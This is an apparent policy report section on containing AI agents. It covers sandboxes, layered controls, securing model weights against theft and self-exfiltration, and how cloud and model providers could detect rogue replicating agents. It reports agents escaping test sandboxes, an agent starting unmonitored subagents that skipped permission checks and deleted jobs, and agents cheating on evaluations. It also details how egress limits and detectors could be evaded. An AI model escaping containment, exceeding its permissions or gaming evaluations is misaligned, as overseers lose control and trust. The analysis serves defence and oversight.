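| Quotas | Whatever limit the cloud account has | 8 GB of memory, 20 GB of disk, two hours |
| Human approval | A prompt before each command | A review of the finished change |
| Logs | On the laptop, where the agent can edit them | On a separate machine that the agent can't write to |

On the laptop, the agent's permissions cover all four requirements for replication. It has a shell, can download an open-weight model, and can use the cloud login to get hardware and keep it running. If the agent is capable enough, the only remaining safeguards are its lack of a reason to copy itself and a developer who reads every prompt carefully.

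In the virtual machine, the agent still has a shell and can do its job. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would not fit on the disk at full size, and a version compressed to about 13.5 GB would fit on the disk but not in memory. A model as small as the one on Saxton's home controller would fit in both. The quotas therefore stop only models large enough to be competent, but if the package server carries no model weights, the agent could not get even a small one. Any copy would also be deleted with the virtual machine after two hours.

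Even with these restrictions, somebody has to review the agent's change properly, because it will later run in the billing system with that system's permissions. Reviewing one finished change is more manageable than judging every command as it appears.

Commercial coding agents already offer parts of the restricted setup. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes tools like OpenAI's Codex that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own files, network restrictions and quotas. Claude Code has permission modes that range from asking about every action to working without interruption. According to the review, the choice depends on how much the user trusts the agent with a particular task.

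### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

The July agents reached the internet through flaws in a package service that OpenAI's test containers shared. In the technical report it published in August, OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Each security goal needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. The company announced changes in four areas:

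- **Network and access protections.** OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet either directly or through another system, apart from a cached internet service for specific jobs. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rules, and workloads should not be able to change their own network boundaries.
- **Confined execution.** High-risk or untrusted code must run in virtual machines. One layer of network isolation applies at the sandbox and another at the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services that could provide a less protected way out.
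- **Regular security testing.** OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses and to check repeatedly that the controls still work. Frequent checks matter because several harmless-looking changes, made weeks apart, can together open a gap.
- **Monitoring.** The company is adding sensors on its machines, tripwires that alert staff when an agent touches them, and a way to halt every test of a given type at once. Other models also read the agents' reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

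Layered controls protect much better when they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three controls fails against 5% of attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). If all three rely on the same service, one flaw in it can defeat them all, and the combined failure rate could be close to 5%.

Even independent layers can fail if agents try often enough. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If all the layers failed together once in 8,000 attempts, 20,000 attempts would still produce two or three escapes. Monitoring therefore has to catch agents that have defeated one layer before they defeat the rest, and somebody has to act on the alert. On June 27, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a test of hacking skills and advised that stopping the test was not necessary.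 The new 30-minute rule addresses that kind of mistake more directly than another monitoring tool would.

The plan is a sensible response to the failures OpenAI found, and its most important improvement is its attention to shared services. But much of the work was still under way in August, and the plan includes no measurement of how often the new sandboxes succeed in containing an agent.

### How official guidance compares

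The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October closely resemble OpenAI's plan. The agencies recommend discarding infrastructure after a single use, so one agent cannot store anything there for the next. They also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels and building ways to stop agents quickly. They address replication explicitly, singling out channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They advise organisations to design controls that assume agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

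The agencies advise using AI systems to attack an organisation's defences only where actions outside the assigned scope could not harm critical systems. This is in some tension with OpenAI's plan for continuous testing by its own models. The caution seems right after the July incident, and automated testers need a sandbox too.

More detailed American guidance is unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the institute's catalogue of security controls to AI. It will include one set of controls for single agents and another for groups. (An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) By October 20, 2026, the only draft NIST had released was an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify).

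### What the controls cost

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, that would rule out the agent fixing the billing software and much of the other work companies want agents for. Restricting access also limits what an agent can do, since it can't repair a system it can't reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. When an agent stalls for lack of a package, the quickest fix is to give it wider access, and people rarely go back to narrow it. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, also warns that limited network access tends to widen.

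Asking a person to approve each action avoids some of this configuration, but people stop paying attention. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an Anthropic test reported by the software site Hyrax, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands placed among the prompts, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

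Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the classifier still let through 116 dangerous commands. A control that misses 11% is useful as one layer but would be a poor substitute for a closed network. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual prompts, so they seem to read plans but approve commands without reading them. Asking them to approve a few consequential decisions should therefore work better than asking about everything.

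Sandboxing can make those few approvals possible. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use, because an agent needs no permission for actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox. A session with 100 prompts would then have 16, well below the number at which people in the test had almost stopped noticing dangerous commands.

Running a separate package server, storage, login system and monitoring for every sandbox would be expensive, so organisations share these services among many sandboxes. Each shared service then connects environments that were meant to be separate, and it often has more access than any of them. An organisation can make a shared service read-only or give each sandbox its own temporary copy, but somebody has to maintain either setup.

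OpenAI's experience gives some idea of how much these controls can disrupt work at a leading laboratory. Its first statement, in July, said the new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". By late August, OpenAI had paused some training, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A company competing with others has a reason to keep such pauses short.

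### Do the controls hold against current models?

Most of the direct evidence is about containers. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) reports that, in tests of 18 scenarios, leading models could often escape badly configured containers, although none solved the hardest scenarios. The full paper on the same tests, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), later added that the public version had become too easy to measure Claude Mythos Preview's ability.

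The researchers deliberately gave each scenario a weakness, and every successful escape in the March results used a type of flaw that was already public, so the results don't show that every container fails. A well-configured, fully patched container would have been harder to escape. But the July agents found unreported flaws, so patching promptly is no longer enough. A container alone is a weak barrier for a leading model with a shell and a reason to escape.

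There is less evidence on virtual machines. AISI ran its containers inside a hardened virtual machine to confine any agent that escaped its container, and it reports no escapes from the virtual machine. But the agents' goal was to get out of the container, so this result is weak evidence of how well a virtual machine would withstand a determined attempt to escape it.

Network controls have a mixed record. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one of the July agents when it tried to reach the internet directly, and the eventual failure was in the shared package service. Network monitoring revealed the cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training and the unauthorised actions in AISI's July test only after the agents had gone outside their tasks, so it limited the damage but did not prevent it.

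Researchers have less often tested quotas, expiring credentials and separate logs individually against current models. The case for these controls rests mainly on long experience with human intruders and on how the controls work. For example, an expired token is useless even to a very capable agent, unless the agent can get another. These controls are also cheap to implement and interfere with few tasks.

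These controls protect only the systems where someone has installed them. A criminal who releases an agent built on an open-weight model will not put it in a sandbox, limit its credentials or cap its spending. Least privilege then helps only on the machines the agent tries to enter, where it leaves less for the agent to take.

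## What keeps model weights from being copied?

An agent that runs on a closed model can escape its sandbox and take over other machines but still be unable to copy itself, because it cannot access its own weights. Developers built most of the controls around those weights to stop human thieves, but the same controls also hinder agents.

### Using a model without holding it

When an agent uses a model through an API, only the model's replies leave the inference server. The model can't output its weights in a reply, since it never receives them as input. To access them, it would need permission to read the file that stores them, like any other program.

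In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, among others, for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document of that name, says that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed the weights. Anthropic could cut off the key, but it would have had no way to disable a copy of the weights on somebody else's disk.

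### Where the weights are exposed

Weights have to be somewhere, and usually they are in several places. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and considered five environments in which a developer must protect them:

- the cluster that trains the model and repeatedly saves its weights to storage;
- the research environment, where staff fine-tune and study trained models;
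- the servers that run the model for the company's own use;
- the servers that run it for customers;
- machines belonging to another organisation that runs the model itself.

Training and research are hard to protect because people constantly change the model and the software around it, whereas a server that only answers customers can do one job in one way. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes keep weights on researchers' laptops, but expected them to move everything into data centres.

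A model's weights are only as secure as their least protected copy. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, so the security of the weights depends partly on those companies. The critical post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* mainly argues that a company's weights are at most as safe as its compute providers. That premise is hard to dispute, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic falls short of its commitments as a result, because they can't inspect the arrangements.

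Agents now work inside these environments too. In one case from Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started unmonitored subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake, and the account mentions no copied weights, but an agent copying a file would not have left such an obvious sign.

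### Fewer people, fewer programs

Most people who work with a model only need to send it prompts, fine-tune it or measure it, and a developer can let them do this through software that doesn't expose the weights. RAND recommends such restricted interfaces from the third of its five security levels upwards. Their code should be simple, use as little outside software as possible and offer only a few kinds of access.

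RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Restricted interfaces make the disagreement less important, because a researcher who can run experiments but can't copy the weights poses much less risk.

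When employees do need access to the weights, a developer can require a second employee to approve each request, so that one stolen password or one dishonest employee is not enough to get it. The rule also works against an agent that has taken over an employee's account, provided the second person reads the request. Two-person approval works best where requests are rare, because people who see too many requests approve nearly all of them, as Anthropic's figures on permission prompts showed.

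Encryption protects weights in storage and while they move between machines, because a thief who copies the encrypted file also needs the key. But an ordinary inference server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder with full control of that server may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor keep the data in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production use.

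### Limiting how fast data can leave

Egress control covers the case in which all the controls above have failed and an intruder, whether a human or an AI agent, can already read the weights. The intruder still has to move them out of the developer's network. Weights are much larger than most data worth stealing, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting outbound data.

A file of one terabyte (1 TB, or 1,000 GB) contains 8 trillion bits. Sending it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

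The 93-day transfer time helps defenders only if someone is monitoring for the transfer. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing it on any given day. A 2.2-hour transfer would almost certainly finish before they noticed. Over 93 days, the chance of going unnoticed falls to 0.95⁹³, or less than 1%. The table applies the same assumption to other sizes.

| Size of file | Example | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at the slower speed |
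|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 GB | 5 trillion parameters, one byte each | 11 hours | 463 days | Practically none |
| 1,000 GB | 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 2.2 hours | 93 days | Under 1% |
| 119 GB | The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model | 16 minutes | 11 days | 57% |
| 54 GB | 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 7 minutes | 5 days | 77% |
| 13.5 GB | 27 billion parameters, half a byte each | 2 minutes | 30 hours | 94% |

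Limits on outbound data protect small models much less than large ones. A limit that makes stealing a 1 TB model nearly hopeless gives defenders little more than a day to catch the theft of a 13.5 GB one. Thieves can also compress a large model before sending it out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could cut the time a theft takes from months to days. A developer that bases its limit on the original file's size is therefore likely to set it too high.

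The limit must be high enough to deliver customers' answers. If a million people each received 5,000 words a day, at six bytes a word, that would be 30 GB a day, or about 2.8 megabits a second. A limit of 1 megabit a second on the whole service would be too low to deliver all of those answers. This may be why RAND found "heated debate" about limiting output rates. Some experts called it an incredibly useful tool that hardly affects legitimate use, while others said it was ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

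*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB by any method. A developer can set a lower limit if it compresses its model's answers, because ordinary language compresses much better than weights do. If the text in the example shrank to a tenth of its size, the service would need less than 0.3 megabits a second. The paper also suggests having the strongest model send out only a few bits at a time, in answer to questions from a weaker model that writes the full reply. That would allow an even lower limit, but customers would get the weaker model's prose.

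A developer can also check answers for smuggled data through inference verification, which tests whether a server's output is what the model should have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining it with egress limits and a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request. The rule would prevent the server from starting a transfer on its own.

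Such checks slow theft but don't stop it completely. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a developer can repeat after every answer without accumulating false alarms. It quickly caught the cruder attempts on all four models in the study, but some attempts that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, moving 1 TB would take about 270 trillion tokens, so bulk theft would be very slow. But a password is a few hundred bits at most and would take fewer than ten thousand tokens. Developers therefore also have to make stolen passwords useless from outside, for example by rejecting any request that doesn't come from an approved network.

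Egress limits don't help against a rogue deployment inside the company. An alert gains time only if someone acts on it, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

### RAND's five levels

Developers commonly use RAND's security levels to describe how secure their weights are without publishing the details. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

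| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, least privilege, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
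| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Output limits enforced in hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in the priority of the operation as much as in the attacker's skill. The institutions in the SL4 row can mount such operations more than a hundred times a year, whereas SL5 concerns the few operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since appeared, which gives developers a target but doesn't mean that any of them has reached it.

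The upper levels are also less certain than they look in the table. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They were all judging human attackers. An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into any row, because it may have a professional's hacking skill and an insider's access, and thousands of copies may be trying at once.

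### What developers say they have reached

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every developer policy it studied committed the company to securing model weights against increasingly capable thieves as its models improve. Companies much less often state publicly what level of security they have reached, though Anthropic has published more than most.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, introduced in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. They are meant to protect weights against most attackers without state backing, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. State attackers with novel methods and "sophisticated insiders" are out of scope. Anthropic says stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. According to the blogger's account, Anthropic repeated these limits in August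 and added that no frontier developer met the higher standard.

On RAND's scale, Anthropic's ASL-3 controls would be close to SL3 for outside criminals and below SL3 for insiders. The insider rating matters more for self-exfiltration. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An agent assigned to maintain the inference servers would have such access. If an agent counts as an insider, the agents best placed to copy their own weights are in a group that the ASL-3 controls were not designed to stop.

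The February report lists ten controls:

1. limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments;
2. approval by a second employee for access to weights;
3. a list of approved programs, with all others blocked on employees' devices;
4. hardware keys for logging in;
5. access only from approved company devices;
6. rules that stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter;
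7. hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts;
8. separation between networks of different sensitivity;
9. central monitoring with automatic detection of anomalies;
10. rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

Anthropic's list of controls is sensible, and most of them would hinder an agent as well as a person. But the list doesn't show how well they work. Anthropic gives no transfer limit, no number of people with access and no results from attempts to steal the weights. It also redacted a note on the second-employee rule and one whole appendix, both for public safety. By August it had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. There are good reasons for this, since publishing a weakness could help attackers, but readers who know that exceptions exist can't tell whether they are trivial.

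Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes later changes. A company-wide effort that began in April reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which implies that at least some had allowed it. It retired shared internal services, the kind of weak point through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Anthropic explained that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, but again gave no numbers.

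### What outsiders could check

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR had a small team read an unredacted version of a related report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public text, and ask Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that self-exfiltration by Opus 4.6 added little to the risk of catastrophe and found the reasoning and information on that point sufficient.

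This is some evidence, because METR saw information that the public could not and was willing to criticise other parts of the report. But it worked from documents and answers to its questions, and did not describe any attempt to break the controls on the weights. Anthropic could also veto publication. The conclusion covers only Opus 4.6, and later Claude models are much better at hacking.

In an earlier version of the review, METR questioned the idea that a model is no more dangerous than an employee if it has no more permissions than one. METR noted that Claude works in so many places that it could find far more openings than any one person. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised its text, but the point still seems right, and it applies more strongly to companies that run thousands of agents.

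The August report had even less outside scrutiny when it came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. Mowshowitz was pleased by how much the company disclosed but remained "unconvinced that they can reliably stop future self-exfiltration". Public evidence doesn't settle whether they can. Nobody has reported a model copying its own weights out of a developer's control, but that could reflect either good security or a lack of determined attempts.

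Protecting model weights is likely to get harder. Anthropic expects new data centres to vary in how secure they are, and attackers to improve faster than defences. It also expects thieves to want weights more as developers close off the easier ways to misuse or imitate a model.

### None of this binds an open-weight model

Two-person approval, encryption and egress limits help only if the weights are secret. RAND notes that once a developer has made a model public, securing particular copies of it has no value. An agent can then download the weights without getting past the developer's controls.

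Once a developer has deliberately released a model's weights, or they have leaked, it can't delete the copies that other people have made. RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### Is open release the decisive loss?

The models that copied their own weights onto another machine in the Fudan and Palisade studies were all open-weight models. Getting the weights is perhaps the hardest of the four requirements for an agent running on a closed model, but if the model is openly released, the agent can simply download them. Open release also lets anyone retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can no longer monitor how people use it or cut off their access.

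A developer that keeps its weights closed can also choose who gets a dangerous model first, which it can't do after publishing them. Anthropic, for example, held Mythos Preview back from general release and used it in Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure important software.

However, the weights are only one of four requirements for autonomous replication, and releasing them openly doesn't ease the shortage of reachable servers with large GPUs. The open models that would be the most capable replicators are also the hardest to find servers for.

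The best open models also trail the best closed ones. AISI estimated the gap at four to eight months. During that time, defenders can find flaws with stronger models than most attackers have, and repair them. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's August report disputes the gap and considers the open model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, but offers no test results. Even if the gap is real, it protects only those who repair their flaws, and open models still gain each closed model's abilities some months later.

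Open weights also benefit safety. The Fudan and Toronto researchers could study replication on isolated machines because they had the weights, and outside scientists can't examine a closed model this way. This is a good argument for releasing models that are too weak to replicate reliably. It is less persuasive for the first model that can, since a developer could give selected researchers access without publishing the weights.

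Open release permanently ends weight security for the released model. It does not yet settle whether the model can replicate, because hardware and access to other people's machines still limit a replicator. Open release would matter more if small open models became good enough to replicate on common hardware, because two of the four requirements would then be easy to meet. Releasing another model no better than those already public changes little. The first release of a model good enough to break into defended machines and stay there would matter most, and no later improvement in weight security could undo it.

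## Who can see or refuse an agent's use of compute?

An agent built on an open-weight model can download its weights freely, but it still needs a machine to run them on. The machine's owner can refuse to let the agent use it, and companies that rent out hardware or sell access to models can also refuse service. But they first have to recognise the agent, and a single copy of a small model looks much like any other customer.

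### Four sources of compute

| Source | Who can refuse | What makes refusal difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Rented from a cloud or hosting company | The provider, or the bank or payment company that handles the bill | Telling the agent apart from ordinary customers |
| Misappropriated from its owner | The owner, and the provider if the machine is in a cloud | Nobody asked them, so they have to notice the use first |
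| Donated by a person | That person, or the company that hosts their machine | The person wants the agent to run |
| Reached through a model provider's interface | The model provider | Another provider may accept the agent |

Criminals have stolen cloud compute for years. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a recent variant in which attackers used AI gateways to mine cryptocurrency. A gateway passes an organisation's requests on to outside models, in this case through Amazon's Bedrock service. An agent running on someone else's cloud account would have an advantage over one that had to open its own, because the real customer would already have passed the provider's checks.

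A rogue deployment inside an AI company also misappropriates compute, in this case the company's own. The company can deny anyone access to its hardware, but an agent's request may look like routine research. One reason to expect such requests is that extra compute would help with many tasks, and METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*).

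Donated compute is the hardest to refuse at the start, because the donor can show a real passport and pay with a real card. An identity check correctly verifies the donor but doesn't stop the agent from running. Some developers have also proposed hosting networks without a central operator, where no single company could refuse an agent, although the owners of individual machines still could.

### What a cloud provider checks

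Cloud providers already have reason to check their customers, because card thieves and cryptocurrency miners try to get computing power without paying for it. The same checks would hinder a replicating agent.

The provider first checks who the customer is. It may ask for only an email address and a phone number, or for an identity document or a company's registration details. An agent has no legal identity, so it has to use a person's or a company's. The models AISI tested in spring 2025 failed a simple version of this check, though AISI expected that to change. Even if an agent passes, the check may give the provider someone to contact.

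A payment card adds a second check, because a bank has usually verified the holder's identity. The provider will also suspend the account if payments stop, which limits how long a copy can run.

Quotas limit how much of a scarce resource one account can rent. Large cloud providers often give new accounts few GPUs or none, and customers have to ask for more. A small quota restricts large models far more than small ones. Eight 80 GB cards would be too few for a trillion-parameter model, which needs at least thirteen, but enough for eight copies of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. A quota of zero is much more useful against small models, because somebody has to review the request for even the first card.

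Providers also look for signs of fraud, such as customer details that conflict with one another or match an account they have already closed. Once an account is open, they watch for unusual use. They will probably notice if an account that has run one small web server for two years suddenly rents forty GPUs.

These checks are weaker across the market than at any one company, because an agent that one provider refuses can apply to another, and smaller providers may check less. Providers could share warnings about suspicious accounts, but they would have to avoid revealing customers' private details to competitors and strangers.

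### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

A provider has records of who logged in to an account and from which network address, which machines the account rented, and for how long. It can also measure how busy the processors are, how much data enters and leaves, and where that data goes. It usually can't tell which model is running or what the model is writing without looking inside the machine.

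These records can reveal a large training run, in which hundreds or thousands of GPUs work for weeks and constantly exchange data. But a single copy of a small model uses one GPU and sends out a modest amount of text, so it could look the same as a shop's customer-service chatbot.

Because rogue copies would be rare, even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a million accounts each rent one GPU and ten of them run a rogue copy. A detector that catches 90% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would raise about 10,000 alerts, of which nine would be correct. Staff would have to investigate about 1,100 accounts for every copy they found.

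A second, independent signal of the same quality would reduce the alerts to about 108, with eight correct. Investigating thirteen accounts to find one copy is feasible. Payment problems, odd login locations and unusual GPU use are therefore much more informative together than alone. The improvement would be smaller if the signals tended to fail on the same accounts.

A fast-growing replicator would be easier to spot than a single copy, because opening many similar accounts, or repeatedly renting machines from one account, would leave a pattern in the provider's existing records. A slower one would be harder to notice but would do less damage while it went unnoticed.

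Network records can reveal misuse too, as when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training.

Confidential computing complicates this kind of monitoring because it would hide a rogue copy from the cloud provider just as it hides a developer's weights from thieves. The provider would still have its billing and network records. Strong privacy is compatible with policies that rely on those records, but not with policies that require providers to identify the model.

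### METR's analysis of rogue replication

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication, in which agents outside human control pay for their own hardware and grow into a large population. The scenario begins with a capable model already beyond its developer's control, through open release, theft or self-exfiltration. METR assumed that the agents could earn money, and estimated that a small share of one existing criminal market would bring them hundreds of millions of dollars a year to spend on compute. It found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming large.

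At the rental prices Air and colleagues quote, $2.50 to $4 an hour, one H100 costs about $21,900 to $35,000 a year. An annual income of $100 million would therefore pay for roughly 2,900 to 4,600 of them, enough to run about 220 to 350 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Each copy of the weights can serve several agents at once, so the number of working agents could be considerably higher.

At first, whether each copy covers its own costs matters more than the population's total income. A copy of a trillion-parameter model running on thirteen H100s has to earn $32.50 to $52 an hour, day and night. If ten agents share it, each must earn $3.25 to $5.20 an hour. That rate allows for no idle time, other costs or money lost when accounts are closed, although it seems modest next to a human wage.

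Refusals affect growth as well as cost. A population grows only if the average copy sets up more than one new copy before it stops running. If each copy makes four attempts to obtain hardware and 30% of them succeed, it sets up 1.2 new copies on average, and the population grows. If providers refuse more often and the success rate falls to 20%, the average is 0.8 and the population eventually dies out. Providers therefore don't have to stop every attempt, and a modest difference in how often they refuse could determine whether the population grows or dies out. Nobody has measured these rates in the real world.

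Several of METR's assumptions look more plausible now than they did in 2024. The Palisade results for Qwen3.6-27B show that a replicator no longer needs a stolen model to have a reasonable chance of replicating in a laboratory. Small models have also made the first machine a replicator needs cheaper.

Researchers have tested the assumption about income much less. Neither the Palisade team nor the Toronto team asked agents to pay for anything. AISI tested whether agents could obtain money, but it used simulated services, so its results can't show that an agent could support itself for a year while real banks and providers were closing its accounts.

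METR has since given more attention to AI companies. In late 2025 it was working toward what it described as the first comprehensive assessment of near-term, industry-wide risk from loss of control of frontier systems, and its 2026 report examined rogue deployments inside companies. An agent running inside a company would not need income, because it would use the company's hardware, and only the company could refuse it compute.

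### Copies that carry no weights

An agent can also spread without copying a model. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026, stores what distinguishes one agent from another in a few text files totaling about 50 KB. The files hold the agent's instructions, a description of its personality and some notes. The harness is public, and the model that generates the agent's output runs on a company's servers.

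An agent could copy those files to another server and start a second instance there with the same instructions and much of the same memory. This isn't self-replication by Air and colleagues' definition, because the weights stay where they were. AISI nevertheless considered this case in RepliBench, calling it "API only".

Such a copy needs no GPU and would run on a cheap rented server. The weights of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model are about a million times larger than 50 KB of text. If outgoing data were limited to 1 megabit a second, stealing those weights would take five days, but sending the text would take less than half a second. Limits on outgoing data that are designed to protect weights are therefore almost useless against this kind of copying.

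The model provider, however, can stop these copies by refusing their requests, because every action the agent takes depends on a reply from the provider's servers. Nobody can stop a copy with its own weights this way. If all the copies use one account, closing it stops them all. The provider also receives the full text of each prompt, so it can see more of what the agent is doing than a cloud company that sees only processor use and network traffic. Many accounts sending nearly identical instructions would be a useful warning sign.

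A provider has to notice misuse before it can stop it. The contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 had access for about two weeks, almost all of it before the company found out. Detection may take even longer on the accounts of business customers whose contracts prevent the provider from keeping their prompts.

A stronger identity check would make it harder to open a new account after losing the old one. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to ask some Claude users to verify their identity, possibly with a government-issued document and in some cases a selfie. The effect on replicating agents would depend mainly on whether the check covered API accounts, because a check limited to Anthropic's own chat app would miss most of these agents.

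An agent could also switch to a different provider's model. It would keep its files but might behave differently, and a weaker model might be unable to continue the work. If the replacement were an open-weight model, several companies might offer it, and the agent could in principle run it on its own hardware. Running it that way would require a GPU, so the limits on hardware would apply again.

Copies without their own model weights are less of a threat than copies with them, as long as only a few companies offer models good enough to run them. But they are easier to create, because an agent that calls a commercial model doesn't have to transfer model weights and start the model. Most of Opus 4's runs in the Palisade study failed at that stage.

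### The US proposal for identity checks

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities. It based the proposal partly on a January 2021 executive order that required it to write rules for verifying the identity of foreign customers. A separate duty to report large AI training runs was based on a second order, from 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

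The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), is broader than its connection with AI training might suggest. It covers free trials and small virtual servers as well as dedicated machines. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to obtain:

- a name and address;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
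- the network addresses from which the customer uses the account.

The provider would then verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other means. It would need a written procedure for customers it could not identify, including when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted or closely monitored use, and when to close an existing account. The same standards would apply to foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

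Under the proposed text, the identity checks would apply to every foreign customer, including one renting a single card. Only the reporting duty depends on training. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* instead describes the identity checks as applying when a foreign customer proposes to train a large model. If the checks were limited in that way, the proposal would have almost no bearing on a running copy of an agent, which does inference and no training.

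The more important gap is that once a provider has established that a customer and its owners are American, the rest of the identity programme would no longer apply to that account. The provider would have to check with reasonable care, so a bare claim to be American would not be enough. But an agent using an American's account, with or without that person's knowledge, would fall outside the programme. The government wrote the proposal with foreign hackers in mind, and exempting Americans makes more sense for that purpose.

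A less prominent part of the text, an exemption from the identity checks, fits the replication problem better. The government could exempt a provider that ran an approved programme to deter abuse. The provider would look for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or anomalous activity, and respond by watching the account, restricting it to trusted forms of payment or closing it. The government would also consider whether the provider had joined a group that shared threat information in ways that protected privacy. Such a programme could catch an agent that had a convincing identity but behaved strangely, which an identity check alone would miss.

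The Department believed that many providers already collected the required information. Gilbert + Tobin suspects this may be "a pious hope" given how far the requirements reach. Hosting companies also responded through i2Coalition, whose *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) says that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. A written programme, document checks and annual certification would cost them more per customer than they would cost Amazon. Exempting small providers would reduce that burden, but an agent refused elsewhere would then know to try them.

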